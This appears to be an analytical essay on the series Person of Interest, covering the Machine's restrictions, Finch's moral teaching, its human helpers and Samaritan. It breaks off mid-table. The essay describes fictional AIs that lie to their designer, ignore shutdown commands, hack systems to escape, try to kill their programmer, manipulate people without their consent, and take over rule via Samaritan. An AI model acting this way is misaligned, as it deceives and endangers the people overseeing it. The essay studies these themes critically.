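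An inspector could have checked the Machine without reading private messages, by comparing a year's planned murders in the city with that year's irrelevant numbers and counting how many the Machine had missed. The government could not do this because the Machine deleted the irrelevant list every night at midnight. The deletion protected people from a permanent file of suspicions, but it also destroyed the best evidence of whether those suspicions were accurate. Finch could have made a rough attempt with the numbers he received, but an outsider would have been a better judge than the Machine's own designer.

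### Root's objection

Root accuses Finch of mutilating a mind and doesn't care much about audits. She argues that a system must be at least as intelligent as a human to understand human behavior, and that Finch therefore created a life. She says he then "ripped out its voice, locked it in a cage" and gave it to corrupt people. When she learns about the erasure in Thornhill's office, she tells him, "You killed it every night."

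Several critics took Root's side, although she is a murderer. PopMatters describes Finch's treatment of the Machine as terrible abuse of a being that can suffer, and Mark (2017), in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’: S02E21*, thought that Finch had basically killed it every day. Sunbunny was less sympathetic, comparing Root to an activist who breaks into laboratories to free diseased monkeys and adding that freeing monkeys makes more sense than freeing a computer.

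Finch gives Root different answers at different times. At first he says that he made "just a machine". By "Zero Day" he concedes that the truth lies somewhere between her view and his. His strongest argument, which he gave Ingram, is that such a powerful intelligence might endanger everyone if it outgrew its design. This argument doesn't depend on whether the Machine has feelings, because a system without any could be just as dangerous. But Finch had heard the Machine beg, and if it does have feelings, the danger can't be the only consideration.

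Root's word "killed" may be too strong. People with severe amnesia lose their memories and go on living, and the Machine kept its basic code and its concern for human life. But it no longer knew who Finch was, and it wanted its memories badly enough to hire an office full of strangers to save them. That is hard to reconcile with "just a machine", unless it wanted to survive only to continue its work. The episode allows for that reading, since the Machine could not have protected anyone if Decima had captured it.

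In the third season, Root asks how badly Finch had to break the Machine to make it care so much about people. He replies that this "didn't break it. It's what made it work." That is a persuasive defense of what he taught the Machine, but it doesn't justify the erasure, which took away whatever the Machine had learned for itself.

Root's objection is stronger against some limits than others. Losing its memory and voice plainly hurts the Machine, if anything can. A ban on officials searching its files doesn't harm it, so Finch could have given Root most of what she wanted and still kept the government out. He partly accepts her objection in 2015. Before restarting the Machine after Samaritan has nearly destroyed it, he swears not to repeat his mistake, and the rebuilt Machine keeps its memories. He also makes it an **open system**, which lets its operators search its data and aim it at chosen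 people, as Samaritan's can. Root's objection never required this change, and he reverses it before the season ends.

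## How Finch taught the Machine to value people

The limits Finch set on the Machine kept people from misusing it and, for a while, kept it from acting on its own, but they gave it no reason to want anyone to live. After a long run of failures, Finch tried to give it one by raising it much as a parent would.

### The versions that failed

"Prophets", a fourth-season episode, returns to the autumn of 2001, when Finch is testing early versions of the Machine. On October 13, he gives one of them a survival problem about two people, Bob and Alice. He wants it to try to save both, but it advises Bob to leave Alice, as TV Tropes' *Prophets* recounts. Finch then finds a line in its code that he didn't write. When he asks who added it, the Machine answers that its administrator did. Finch is the administrator, so he knows it is lying, and he shuts it down.

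On November 29, another version refuses to let Ingram log in. It tells Finch that he is its administrator and Ingram is not, then starts hacking Ingram's laptop. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, it is looking for a way out into the world. Finch types commands to stop it, but it ignores them, so he pulls the plug.

On December 31, Finch runs several versions of the Machine side by side to see which works best. When they learn what he is doing, they try to destroy one another. The last one tries to suffocate him by overheating a server to start a fire, which would make the room's fire-suppression system release halon gas. Finch puts the fire out and smashes the computer with a hammer.

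Finch later counts 43 versions, only one of which never tried to trick or kill him. The Person of Interest Wiki gives the same total, so he discarded 42. If the October version was among the first, he went through about one every two days.

The three failed versions treat Finch and Ingram as obstacles to their goals and show no hatred of Finch. Finch says that human beings are born friendly but that AIs "are only born with objectives." This overstates how friendly people are at birth, since they also need years of upbringing, but it explains the fire. A system that has only a task has no reason to care whether its programmer can breathe. TV Tropes connects Finch's view with real theories about advanced AI and gives the example of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips uses up everything else in the world, including people, because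 nothing in its aim counts against doing so.

Finch could have added a rule after each failure, but a rule covers only what its author has thought of, and he had evidently not thought of the halon. A system that valued his life would not need a rule about halon. He tells Ingram that he will try once more the next day and that he has to teach the system how to care.

### Lessons in the park

The 43rd version of the Machine starts up on January 1, 2002. Finch first asks whether it can see him and tell who he is. In February he tests it with a game of hide and seek, and by June he is teaching it to follow persons of interest through New York's surveillance feeds. These lessons train its perception. He teaches it morals later and less systematically, when it does something he dislikes, such as protecting only him outside the casino, or asks him for something.

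One day, probably in 2003, the Machine asks Finch to teach it chess. He sets up a board in Battery Park and waits for hours while it considers its first move. When a passerby offers him a game, he explains that he is playing with a friend who is shy and "somewhat indecisive." The transcript in *Harold imparts advice to an Artificial Intelligence in its infancy* records the lesson that follows. Finch counts 72,084 possible games by the second move and 9 million by the third, and the Machine texts him the figure for the fourth, 318 billion. Finch tells it that nobody could predict them all, "even you." He says the first move can therefore be terrifying, but a player who gets it wrong has almost endless ways to fix it, so the Machine should "simply relax, and play."

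Playing chess with Finch, the Machine starts by moving a pawn one square, which is among the worst openings. In a later game, it favors the queen and sacrifices her, and Finch wins. By the end of the afternoon, it can beat him easily, and it asks for another game.

Finch declines and says he doesn't enjoy chess. He explains that the game comes from a brutal age when everyone believed that some people were worth more than others. He tells the Machine that "Real people aren't pieces" and that it can't assign more value to some of them than to others. He says that anyone who looks on the world as a game of chess "deserves to lose."

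Finch teaches the Machine two lessons that are hard to combine. To play chess well, it has to learn what each piece is worth and when to sacrifice one. Finch then forbids it to think about people that way, but he doesn't tell it what to do when it can't save everyone. He says only that he doesn't envy the decisions it will have to make.

### Searching for a way out

The Machine faces one of these decisions in "If-Then-Else", first broadcast on January 6, 2015. Samaritan has attacked the New York Stock Exchange, and prices are collapsing. Finch, Reese, Root and Fusco go into the basement to install software that will stop the crash, but they walk into a trap, and Samaritan's agents pin them down in a break room. Shaw is on a subway train with a man who has the security codes they need. Another passenger, Gary, is wearing a bomb and threatening to set it off.

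Root asks the Machine what to do, and it starts simulating plans. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else*, its primary objective is to get the team out alive and its secondary objective is to stop the crash. If a plan ends badly, the Machine discards it, returns to the present and tries another. Viewers see three of these plans. The episode's title comes from a basic programming instruction that tells a computer to do one thing if a condition holds and something else if it doesn't.

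| Option | What the team does | Whom Shaw asks for advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336,742 | Finch and Root go to the server room while Reese and Fusco secure the elevator | Reese | Shaw shoots Gary and doesn't get the codes. Finch dies, Samaritan captures the others and the market collapses. |
| 506,738 | Reese and Fusco go to the server room while Finch and Root secure the elevator | Reese | Shaw shoots Gary and doesn't get the codes. Reese and Root die and the market collapses. |
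| 833,333 | All four go to the server room and then to the elevator | Fusco | Shaw talks Gary out of it and gets the codes. The team stops the crash, but its chance of getting out alive is 2.07%. |

Viewers don't learn that the first plan is a simulation until Finch has died in it and the screen shows a return to real time. Adams (2015) calculated in SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest - If-Then-Else - Review* that about 25 minutes of the episode cover 13.5 seconds of the characters' lives. If the Machine numbered its options in the order it tried them, it tried about 60,000 a second.

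The Machine still runs short of time, so for the third plan it simplifies the simulation and replaces the characters' dialogue with descriptions of it. Reese's line becomes "Coolly delivered sadistic warning", and Fusco kisses Root just because they are in a simulation. The exact words don't affect who lives, so the Machine can leave them out to finish sooner. It can do this because it knows these people well. It correctly predicts, every time, that Fusco will ask whom Root is talking to.

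When time runs out, the Machine has found no plan that it expects to succeed, so it chooses the best one so far. It is applying the first half of the chess lesson, that a player who can't examine every game has to make a move and deal with what follows. Finch's reassurance that a player can nearly always repair a mistake holds only for chess and simulations. The Machine could start again when Finch died in the first simulated plan, but it won't be able to once it carries out a plan for real.

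In reality the team stops the crash, but the agents trap them at the elevator and shoot Reese and Root. Their chance of survival is about 1.3% and falling. Then Shaw arrives, which the Machine had not foreseen, and the chance rises to more than 20%. The elevator won't move until somebody presses a button across the room. Shaw kisses Root, pushes her back inside and runs to press it. As the doors close, the others watch Martine Rousseau, one of Samaritan's assassins, shoot Shaw. Two episodes later, viewers learn that Shaw is alive.

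### Does the Machine obey the chess lesson?

The reviewer sunbunny thought the Machine had clearly learned the lesson. If it had been willing to sacrifice a pawn, the obvious choice was Fusco, the most replaceable member of the team. Instead, it looked for a plan that could save everyone, even though the odds were terrible. The A.V. Club's review of the episode also said the Machine's choice treated every piece as equally valuable, but described its reasoning as closer to weighing harms against benefits. It lets the team risk their lives for the good of the world "because the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few."

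Both readings have a basis in Finch's lesson, which contains the two rules that everybody's life has equal value and that nobody is a thing to sacrifice. Suppose the Machine had found another plan, in which Fusco stays behind to hold off the gunmen and certainly dies, while the other three each have an even chance of living. On average, 1.5 people would survive. The chosen plan has a 2.07% chance of success, so if all four live or die together, it saves about 0.08 people on average. A Machine that only counted every life equally would leave Fusco behind. Even if it drew lots to avoid ranking anyone, it would still be sacrificing someone. Only Finch's second rule forbids this, and following it here would save far fewer people on average.

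The episode never reveals whether the Machine found such a plan. But every plan it discards on screen involves a death in the team, and the one it chooses doesn't depend on anybody dying. Everyone shares the danger, rather than one person being sacrificed to save the rest. The four had also gone to the exchange knowing that they might not come back. Fusco's agreement counts for less than the others', however, because he is risking his life on the Machine's orders and nobody has told him that it exists.

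Crooks and Liars' *A Machine's Gotta Have A Code* (2015) suggests other ways the Machine might have won. It could have abandoned the stock market to protect the team, or told them to throw grenades at everyone, including bystanders. Abandoning the stock market might not have helped, since the gunmen were already outside the door. Using grenades would have broken Finch's rules, and the reviewer adds that some of the team would have refused. The Machine's values rule out some strategies before it starts searching, which lowers its chance of winning.

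Other evidence is less favorable to the Machine. A contributor to Nice Girls TV's *PERSON OF INTEREST ROUNDTABLE* thought it was still trying to save Finch ahead of the others. The Machine rejects the second plan, in which Finch survives, but the market collapses in that plan too, so it had another reason to reject it. The Person of Interest Wiki explains the failures in terms of usefulness, saying the Machine needs Finch to operate, Root to communicate with the team and Reese to carry out missions. If that is how the Machine sees them, it is still treating them as chess pieces. Neither objective covers Gary or Samaritan's gunmen, although Finch's lesson applies to bombers and enemies too. The Machine chooses a plan in which Gary lives, but Shaw also gets the codes in that plan.

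Gary's rescue also supports Finch, because it depends on Shaw asking Fusco, rather than Reese, for advice. Fusco tells her about a policeman who killed himself, and she persuades Gary that he isn't alone. A chess player would have ranked Fusco lowest, but his advice saves the train and the market. The Machine had to simulate what Fusco might say to discover this, because a fixed table of what each person is worth could not have shown it.

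Sameen Shaw's sacrifice doesn't break Finch's rule, because she chooses it herself and the Machine hadn't planned on her being there. Adams found the Machine's search for a way to help Shaw so desperate that it seemed like a person shouting. Root is the one who reasons like a chess player afterward, telling Finch in the season finale that she "didn't wanna sacrifice Sameen either", but that the world would be worse if the Machine died.

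### Father and child

In the same finale, Samaritan has nearly destroyed the Machine because the Machine gave away its hiding place to save Finch and Root. The Machine calls Finch "Father", apologizes for failing him and says, "I didn't know how to win. I had to invent new rules." A chess player would not expose the king to save two other pieces, but the Machine took that kind of risk. It did so for the two people closest to it, so its choice is better evidence of attachment than of the impartial care that Finch wanted to teach.

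Many viewers see Finch and the Machine as father and child. TV Obsessive calls him its "Dadmin", a blend of "dad" and "admin". Trapero-Llobera (2020), in *Tales from the cyborg society*, a study of recent stories about AI, sees this relationship in their walks, their intellectual games and the Machine's help in finding him a partner. In her account, Finch and the Machine teach each other. The Machine makes up for the affection missing from Finch's life and holds his memories, so it becomes his alter ego, and he comes to know himself better by raising it. While working on a generator under the stock exchange, Finch talks about his own father and says he remembers everything his father taught him. Root answers that Finch has taught the Machine well.

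Comparing Finch to a father explains why he relies on example, correction and stories instead of more code, and why he can't be sure of the result. But the comparison makes him look kinder than he was, because he discarded 42 versions of the Machine before keeping one, and then erased that version's memories every night. Nolan, in Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*, said that Finch had made a life and then "turned it back into a machine by preventing it from growing."

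Finch is also afraid of the Machine. In "Prophets", more than a year after it escaped, he tells Root that it has regained its voice and memory "and it terrifies me." He adds that he had controlled it only by crippling it. He has taught the Machine to care about people, but he can't tell whether it behaved well because of that teaching or because of the restrictions he put on it. TV Obsessive points out that viewers can judge this better than Finch can, because they see the Machine's simulations while he sees only the instructions that result.

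### Taught or assumed

Crooks and Liars concluded from "If-Then-Else" that moral lessons can be learned. The reviewer credited the human who trained the Machine and noted that Finch, unlike Samaritan's designer, had been able to get rid of the unstable versions. This selection may explain more of the Machine's character than the teaching does. If Finch shuts down every version that misbehaves, he will eventually be left with one that behaves well, whatever he has taught it. He might also be left with one that lies better than the October version did. Teaching had not been enough for the October version, which failed a moral problem that Finch set it too.

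The series skips the most important step, because no scene between the fire on the last night of 2001 and the first lessons of 2002 shows Finch changing anything that would make the 43rd version care when the others did not. By the time of his chess speech, the Machine already asks him questions and waits for his answers. When he says "please remember this", he is appealing to a listener who cares what he thinks. A system that had only objectives would have understood the speech but found no reason in it to change.

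The series shows that the lessons last. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the chess afternoon became part of the Machine's basic training material, which would explain how the lesson survived the nightly erasures. The Machine kept sending numbers after its escape, which is good evidence that it really cares about people, but not that Finch's teaching produced that care.

After Root's death, Finch tells the Machine, which now speaks with her voice, that he never taught it how to love. The Machine answers that he did, because he taught it to see everyone, and it now sees thousands of versions of each person, including what they could become. "And what is love, if not being seen?" it asks. It has literally seen such versions in its simulations, where it watched its friends live and die in many variations of the same few minutes. But Samaritan also sees everyone through the same cameras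 and does not love them, so something the Machine doesn't mention must have made it care about what it saw.

The fifth-season episode "SNAFU" comes closest to showing the teaching at work. Finch has just restarted the Machine after its near-destruction, and it has lost its sense of time, so everything it has ever recorded seems to be happening today. It relives Finch's 42 attempts to kill it, Root's murders and Reese's work for the CIA, classifies all three people as threats, and sends an assassin after Reese. Its records are accurate, but it can't tell that these people have changed.

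Finch shows the Machine a picture of every person it helped to save, instead of adding a rule against killing his friends. He begins with a doctor named Megan Tillman, ends with Grace, and explains what the team did for each person. The pictures give the Machine a fixed point in time and a reason to judge the team differently, and it accepts Finch as its administrator again. This time viewers see the whole process, from the failure to the lesson to the change in behavior. But the pictures work only because the Machine already thinks saving people is good.

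## How the Machine acts through people

The Machine has no body, so it relies on people to protect others. It can ring a telephone, change an airline ticket and move money, but a person has to step between the killer and the victim. Some of these helpers know what they are working for, while others think they have a rich and secretive employer.

### Finch and Reese

When Finch and Reese get a number, they know who sent it and roughly what it means, and they can ignore it. In the third season, Reese tries to quit the team after a corrupt policeman, Patrick Simmons, shoots Carter dead. He sets off abroad, but the Machine changes his booking, so he ends up on the plane with Owen Matthews and the assassins. Reese blames Finch for the change until Finch convinces him otherwise.

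Reese can choose whether to act on a number, but the Machine gives him no real choice when it changes his plane ticket. By the time he understands there is a job to do, he is in the air, and if he refused he would probably die with everyone else. He may have forgiven the Machine, since he later goes back to work for Finch of his own accord, but it still tricked him into a job after he had resigned.

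### Root takes instructions

Root knows the Machine better than anyone except Finch, but she often knows less than Reese does about why she is doing something. At the end of the second season, Finch and Reese commit her to a psychiatric hospital, where the Machine calls her on a corridor telephone and asks if she can hear it. "Absolutely," she says. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine calculates while she is there that making her its analog interface has a 28% chance of putting her in serious danger of capture or death. It also calculates that if she carries out a murder she has threatened, there is a 12% chance that this will lead to Finch's death. It can't calculate whether it will succeed in giving her a new purpose, but it goes ahead.

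On her first mission, Root drugs Shaw and ties her to a steering wheel to get her help, then gets herself locked up in a secret CIA prison to free a hacker named Jason Greenfield. She gives him money for a new life in South America and says she is only following orders. The purpose of the mission becomes clear at the end of the season, when Greenfield is one of three hackers who help her prepare the servers that will hide the team from Samaritan.

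The Machine usually talks to Root through an earpiece. After Control destroys the hearing in her right ear, Root blackmails a doctor into giving her an implant, which lets the Machine reach her even when its enemies jam the signal. Michelle Parke, in a conference abstract, says the show uses Root to explore what happens when human and machine join. Root still makes her own choices. The Machine sends her to Cyrus Wells, a janitor whose eye can open a laboratory that Decima wants to rob, and he tells her about two friends who died when a gunman attacked their office. Root had sent the gunman. She has to choose between saving Wells and protecting the laboratory's processor, which Samaritan needs. She saves Wells, Decima gets the processor, and the Machine goes on working with her.

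TV Obsessive suggests three reasons why the Machine might have wanted Root, and suspects that each played some part: to make her a better person, to have a devoted follower who would do what the others wouldn't, and to have a real connection with somebody. The Machine tells Root not to kill Hersh when she has him at her mercy, which supports the first reason. But her devotion was evidently useful too, because she kidnapped Shaw, the kind of job Finch would have turned down.

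### Harper Rose and Mr. Thornhill

Harper Rose (Annie Ilonzeh), a con artist, enters the story as a number in the fourth season, after she steals from a marijuana dispensary without knowing that a gang called the Brotherhood protects it. Reese saves her twice. She then gets encrypted messages from someone named Thornhill who wants to hire her. Thornhill, the invented businessman whose staff typed the Machine's memories back in, has the money to pay her. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Ernest Thornhill*, he opened a bank account with one penny in November 2012 and had $20 million within a day.

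When the Brotherhood captures Reese and Fusco, the Machine, using the name Thornhill, offers Harper whatever price she names to save Fusco. She gets Fusco out, but the gang's leader catches her and prepares to execute her along with the others, until Reese breaks free with the Machine's help. The Person of Interest Wiki's *Harper Rose* says she still doesn't know what Thornhill is, and the messages keep coming. In the series finale, the Machine uses the same name to hire snipers, who rescue Reese and Fusco.

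By "Synecdoche", near the end of the fifth season, Harper knows about the Machine. Reese, Shaw and Fusco have gone to Washington to stop an attempt on the president's life, and strangers keep turning up to help them. Harper gets Fusco away from the Secret Service by posing as a Homeland Security agent, and seems surprised that it works. Her partners are Logan Pierce, a technology billionaire, and Joey Durban, whose number came up in the show's third episode (Doux Reviews, 2016). The three work for the Machine as a second team. It gave Reese's team the president's number and gave Harper's team Reese's number, so they were following Reese to protect him, as he usually does for others.

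The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest says goodbye to the numbers* considers it sensible to recruit people the first team has saved, since they already know what they are fighting for. Their gratitude also makes them easier to recruit, which helps the Machine but puts them in a slightly uncomfortable position. Flickering Myth sees the three recruits as a backup in case Finch and Reese fail: another rich eccentric, another ex-soldier and another woman of many identities. Both teams wonder how many more teams there are. The Machine evidently does not tell its helpers about one another, which protects the others if Samaritan captures one of them, but also means that no human knows everything the Machine is doing.

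### The congressman in "Death Benefit"

"Death Benefit", first broadcast on April 15, 2014, is about what the Machine may ask its helpers to do. Vigilance, a violent group opposed to surveillance, has exposed Northern Lights, and the government has shut the program down. The Machine now sends the relevant numbers to Root. Finch calls Reese to Washington about Roger McCourt (John Heard), a congressman from Illinois who heads the House Rules Committee, which can speed a bill through Congress or stop it. McCourt is a prominent critic of government surveillance, so Decima and Vigilance might each want him dead.

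Reese fires several shots near McCourt so that the Secret Service will guard him, then takes an agent's place. He finds nobody who wants to hurt McCourt. A ragged man who approaches McCourt in a restaurant is a guest, because McCourt has a standing offer to dine with any homeless person who walks in. Then men from Decima open fire on Reese. He drives off with McCourt, and Root sends Shaw, who helps them escape, taking one of the gunmen with them. They hide in a house whose owners are on vacation.

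The gunman's phone contains orders to protect McCourt. The gunman says that while he was watching, only Reese and Finch came after the congressman. Finch looks at McCourt's investments and finds two weeks of unusually profitable trades. McCourt admits that Decima gave him stock tips in return for hurrying through a law that would give it access to the government's surveillance feeds. He sees no contradiction in this, because he distrusts the government and thinks a private company would do the job better. Reese finally realizes that he and Finch are the threat McCourt needs protection from.

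Finch tries to talk McCourt out of the deal, then tries to pay him to drop it. McCourt replies that people "want to be protected, they just don't want to know how." Finch had said the same thing to Reese in the first episode, as the A.V. Club's review of the McCourt episode points out.

Reese is ready to kill McCourt, but Finch says he will leave if the team does it. Reviewers disagree about Shaw. Doux Reviews' *We're entering uncharted territory* (2014) says she decides that killing for an AI is a step too far, while the A.V. Club calls her conflicted. In dialogue that a reader quoted in response to Doux Reviews, however, she sides with Reese. She says she has got used to saving people, but that they have only managed it by trusting the Machine, so they should trust it now if it wants McCourt gone.

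Reese draws his gun and walks in on McCourt, who is waiting in the study. When the police burst in several minutes later, they find McCourt motionless on a couch. Reese, Finch and Shaw flee through the woods, and a bullet hits Shaw in the leg. Viewers don't learn that McCourt is alive until he telephones a senator. According to the A.V. Club, the police interrupted the argument before anyone had settled it, but the Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* says that Reese spared McCourt. The wiki's version seems more likely, since Reese was armed and had several minutes to shoot him.

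### Did the Machine ask for a killing?

The Machine sent only a nine-digit number, and Mark Watches (2017) sets out two ways to read it. The Machine may simply have seen that the team was likely to kill McCourt once it received his number. Or it may have counted his deal with Decima as an act that would kill others, and wanted the team to save them by killing him. The first reading is circular, because Reese would never have gone near McCourt without the number. The second makes McCourt a perpetrator like Diane Hansen, but the team had stopped Hansen without killing her.

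A reader of Doux Reviews adds that if the Machine had wanted McCourt dead, it could have sent Root, who does what it tells her. By giving the number to Finch's team instead, it left the decision to people who might refuse, and it didn't send Root to kill him after they did. But Finch, who knows the Machine best, admits that it might ask for a death if that would save a great many lives, and Root, who speaks for the Machine, later talks as though the killing had been the plan. Root had phoned Shaw only minutes before Shaw came to the rescue, so the team might have found out what the Machine wanted by calling her back, but they argue about it without her.

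### The arguments for and against

Reese argues that killing McCourt would sacrifice one life to save many. Samaritan will have none of the Machine's limits, McCourt is about to help switch it on, and he has refused every alternative. Reese also reminds Finch that inaction has consequences, "Like with Simmons and Joss." When Finch protests that he never meant the Machine to get people killed, Reese asks what he thinks happened to the terrorists whose numbers went to the government. Reese and Shaw used to kill such people for a living. Finch, who for years had accepted killings by people he didn't have to meet, has no good answer.

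Finch replies that McCourt is corrupt but not a terrorist, and says, "We are not assassins, we protect people." If the Machine is now asking them to commit murder, he says, "that's a place I can't go." He is refusing more than arguing, but there are good arguments for his refusal.

The team could easily be wrong. Reese had watched Hansen for days and mistaken a murderer for a victim, and now he proposes to treat a number as an order to kill, though the numbers have never contained instructions. Shaw's advice to trust the Machine is odd, because she once trusted Research in the same way and killed an innocent engineer.

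They could also have exposed the congressman, who headed a powerful committee, for insider trading. Finch had the evidence but only threatened to report it. A front-page story would have put more pressure on the congressman, and an arrest would have made it hard for him to rush a bill through the House. The kidnapping would have made Finch an awkward witness, but anyone could have checked the trades. Exposure might have failed or taken too long, but they could have tried it before deciding that only death would stop him.

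The wiki compares the choice to the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Everyone in that puzzle knows what diverting the train will do, but the team can't be sure what killing McCourt would achieve. It would prevent a vote and therefore a law, which might prevent what other people would otherwise do with Samaritan. McCourt is less innocent than the person on the track, but he is several steps away from any killing.

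Reese's arithmetic can still favor killing McCourt when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose Samaritan will kill 10,000 people and McCourt's death has a one in a hundred chance of preventing it. On average, killing him saves 100 lives. But the same reasoning would justify killing the senator who supports the plan, the engineers who are building Samaritan and whoever takes over McCourt's committee. When the feared disaster is large enough, almost anyone who contributes to it becomes a target, and the Machine's helpers would be doing what they fear Samaritan will do. This seems the best reason for Finch's rule, and it applies even in a case where breaking the rule might have turned out well.

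### What the refusal costs

McCourt calls Senator Ross Garrison (John Doman) and promises to get the law passed. Garrison then lets Greer, the head of Decima, test Samaritan on New York's surveillance feeds for 24 hours. Greer is supposed to use it to find a terrorist, but he first orders it to find Harold Finch. Samaritan can't, so Decima abducts Grace, Finch's former fiancée, and Finch gives himself up in exchange for her. By the end of the season, Samaritan is running permanently and the team is living under false names. Root tells Finch that any hope of preventing this ended when they let McCourt live.

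She may be wrong. Greer had also secretly created Vigilance, and he staged a bombing in its name to frighten the government into giving him the feeds permanently. He prepared so thoroughly that he would probably have found another congressman. But the delay might have saved lives, and Catholic World Report's *Who watches the watchers?*, which admires the team's refusal to kill, accepts that people die because of it. Finch doesn't keep to his principles either. After Root's death, he steals a computer virus from a military base and keeps a guard quiet by threatening to move the man's sick daughter to the bottom of the heart transplant list. He says he has intended nothing but good for a long time and it hasn't got them very far.

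### Who can say no?

The team usually tells the people it protects some of the truth. Reese and Finch pose as security consultants when they warn McCourt that Decima is trying to kill him, which they believe at the time. Finch saves a pollster, Simon Lee, by tricking him into thinking that his accurate work was wrong. Root warns Grace, correctly, that Decima will seize her if she walks out of a police station. But Grace believes that Finch died years ago, and she is blindfolded when he passes her on the bridge where Decima exchanges them. Reese later hands her an envelope and tells her that she has a job in Italy. Grace gains a job, unlike Dana, the nurse whose application vanished because of a hidden protector. She can turn it down, but she doesn't know what she would risk by staying.

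The team sometimes protects people against their wishes. Reese kidnaps the married publishers to keep them alive, and he ties McCourt up. Sandra Miesel, who reviewed the series for Catholic World Report, says people in it cannot be protected against their wishes, which is true in some cases. When Finch warns a young mathematician, Claire Mahoney, to give up a dangerous puzzle, she ignores him and he can't stop her. The team seems to respect a refusal when it has no practical way around it, or when the danger is not immediate.

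The helpers' consent is harder to judge. Root agrees in advance to whatever the Machine may ask, as a soldier does, and the Wells case shows that she can still put a person ahead of the mission. But she agreed in a locked ward, to a voice she believed was a god's. Her consent would count for more if she knew the odds the Machine had calculated.

Harper agrees to particular jobs at her own price and knows how dangerous the Brotherhood is. But she doesn't know that another AI is hunting the Machine and killing its helpers, so she can't account for that risk when she sets her fee. People can consent to work without knowing who ultimately owns their company, but not if the missing fact would affect their decision, as it would for a courier who unknowingly agrees to deliver a bomb. Harper stays on after learning the truth, so she might have agreed from the start, but the Machine accepted the risk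 for her before it could know whether she would.

Fusco has more to complain about than Harper. For years he risks his life for the numbers without knowing where they come from. In the last season, he goes looking for missing people and is nearly buried in a tunnel with their bodies. Finch still won't explain, saying that ignorance keeps Fusco safe. Fusco points out that it doesn't, and quits rather than keep working without an explanation. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Reese tells him about the Machine two episodes later, and he comes back.

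Helpers who don't know whom they work for can't tell which side they are on. Harper's messages from Thornhill could as easily have come from Samaritan, which recruits people in much the same way. One recruit is Jeff Blackwell, a former convict who doesn't understand what his new employer is. Root tries to make him understand, but he keeps the job. He later shoots at Finch from a building above the road and kills Root instead.

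## Samaritan: the same powers without the limits

Samaritan and the Machine were both built to detect terrorists after September 11. While Finch worked on the Machine in secret, his old friend from MIT, Arthur Claypool (Saul Rubinek), was building Samaritan for the NSA. Claypool cared more about how it worked than what it did. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*, he explains that it both watches people and understands what it is watching.

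### Thirty seconds of life

By February 2005, Claypool thought his program was "too perfect". He forced it to delete parts of its own code so that it would have to repair itself, and after ten hours it did, having gone through 360,000 versions. "It was going to either live, or die trying, and it lived," he says. No chip of the time could support it at full power, so he ran it for only thirty seconds. The next day, officials came to destroy the project. They said they were protecting civil liberties, but they had just confirmed that the Machine worked and evidently saw no need for two such systems.

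Finch kept the only version of the Machine that never tried to trick or kill him, while Claypool kept the version of Samaritan that survived. Claypool could hardly have found out in thirty seconds whether it was honest, and TV Tropes doubts that he got it right, since he never had a chance to test it. In the last season, Finch calls Claypool a good man and assumes that John Greer, the head of Decima, corrupted Samaritan. Greer denies it, and he may be telling the truth, since an early version of the Machine lied to Finch without anyone having corrupted it.

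Greg Plageman described the idea to Maass as a question. Finch had built an AI that he supposed was sympathetic to humankind, but what if someone built one without considering that at all?

Claypool hid two tape drives holding Samaritan's core code in a bank. Almost nine years later, when he is dying of a brain tumor, the Machine sends Finch his number. Vigilance and Control both want the drives, and Control has been posing as Claypool's dead wife. In the bank vault, Finch tells Claypool about the Machine and persuades him to destroy the drives. But the bank manager locked in with them is an impostor who has already swapped the drives for copies. She delivers the originals to Greer, who shoots her. Everyone else who wanted Samaritan now believes it is gone.

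### Greer looks for data

Greer (John Nolan) has reasons to distrust human rulers. In the flashbacks of "The Cold War", British intelligence orders him to kill a Soviet agent who turns out to be working for the British too. The real traitor is Greer's own deputy director, whom Greer kills before leaving the service. After that, he might well prefer to be ruled by Samaritan, which has no country to betray.

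Decima steals generators and a fast enough processor, but Samaritan also requires the government's surveillance feeds. Greer offers Samaritan to Senator Garrison as a system that, unlike the Machine, will obey the government. Garrison can deny all knowledge of it, and Decima will take the blame if anything goes wrong. On TV Tropes' reading, Greer never meant to keep this bargain, because he considers having Garrison killed when reminded of it. Finch had expected a more ordinary betrayal, and warned Congressman McCourt that Decima would sell its information to the highest bidder. McCourt was confident that the highest bidder would always be the United States. According to TV Tropes, he didn't consider that Decima might want something other than money.

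During the one-day test in New York, Samaritan finds several dozen terrorists in four hours. It can only watch and follow, because Decima doesn't yet have the hardware to switch on its reasoning. Greer is still the operator, and because Samaritan is an open system, he can order it to find Finch, who has nothing to do with terrorism.

### The staged crisis of "Deus Ex Machina"

Greer had begun preparing the crisis years before, anonymously recruiting Peter Collier (Leslie Odom Jr.) for Vigilance in 2010. Collier was useful to him because he was justifiably angry. The government had falsely accused Collier's brother of terrorism and held him without trial, and the brother had killed himself.

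In the third-season finale, first broadcast on May 13, 2014, Collier has kidnapped Finch, Greer, Control, Garrison and a presidential aide named Rivera. He puts them on trial for spying on the public and believes he is broadcasting the trial to the whole world. He kills Rivera, and his jury finds Control guilty. To save her life, Finch confesses that he built the Machine.

Decima's gunmen then storm the building, and Greer tells Collier who recruited him. He adds that the broadcast went only to an office across town, so the public has not heard Finch's confession. Greer has had a bomb wired to explode when the building's electricity comes back on. Hersh, who once let a terrorist's bomb go off at a ferry terminal, dies trying to defuse this one. Garrison sees the explosion and authorizes Greer to activate Samaritan.

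Greer engineered the crisis to put Samaritan in power. Samaritan had no part in the planning, since its reasoning was not yet running. The plan succeeded partly because Garrison had been a hostage himself and had good reason to be frightened. An investigation of Vigilance's money and orders might have led to Greer, but Garrison decided within minutes of the blast.

When Samaritan comes online, it asks Greer for his commands. According to TV Tropes, he responds by asking, "What, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" Samaritan replies that it is calculating a response. Greer had already told Finch that he never intended to control Samaritan. He believes the world needs structure, and that an AI would provide it by pure logic, free of human weaknesses. From then on he serves as Samaritan's "primary asset". In the fifth season he suffocates in a trap meant for Finch.

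Greer's argument has a gap because logic can determine how to reach an aim, but not which aim to pursue. When Samaritan asked for commands, Greer could have given it the purpose that Claypool had no time to teach it, but he declined. His offer to obey Samaritan was also a decision he made alone on behalf of everyone else.

### The two designs compared

| | The Machine as Finch built it | Samaritan |
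|---|---|---|
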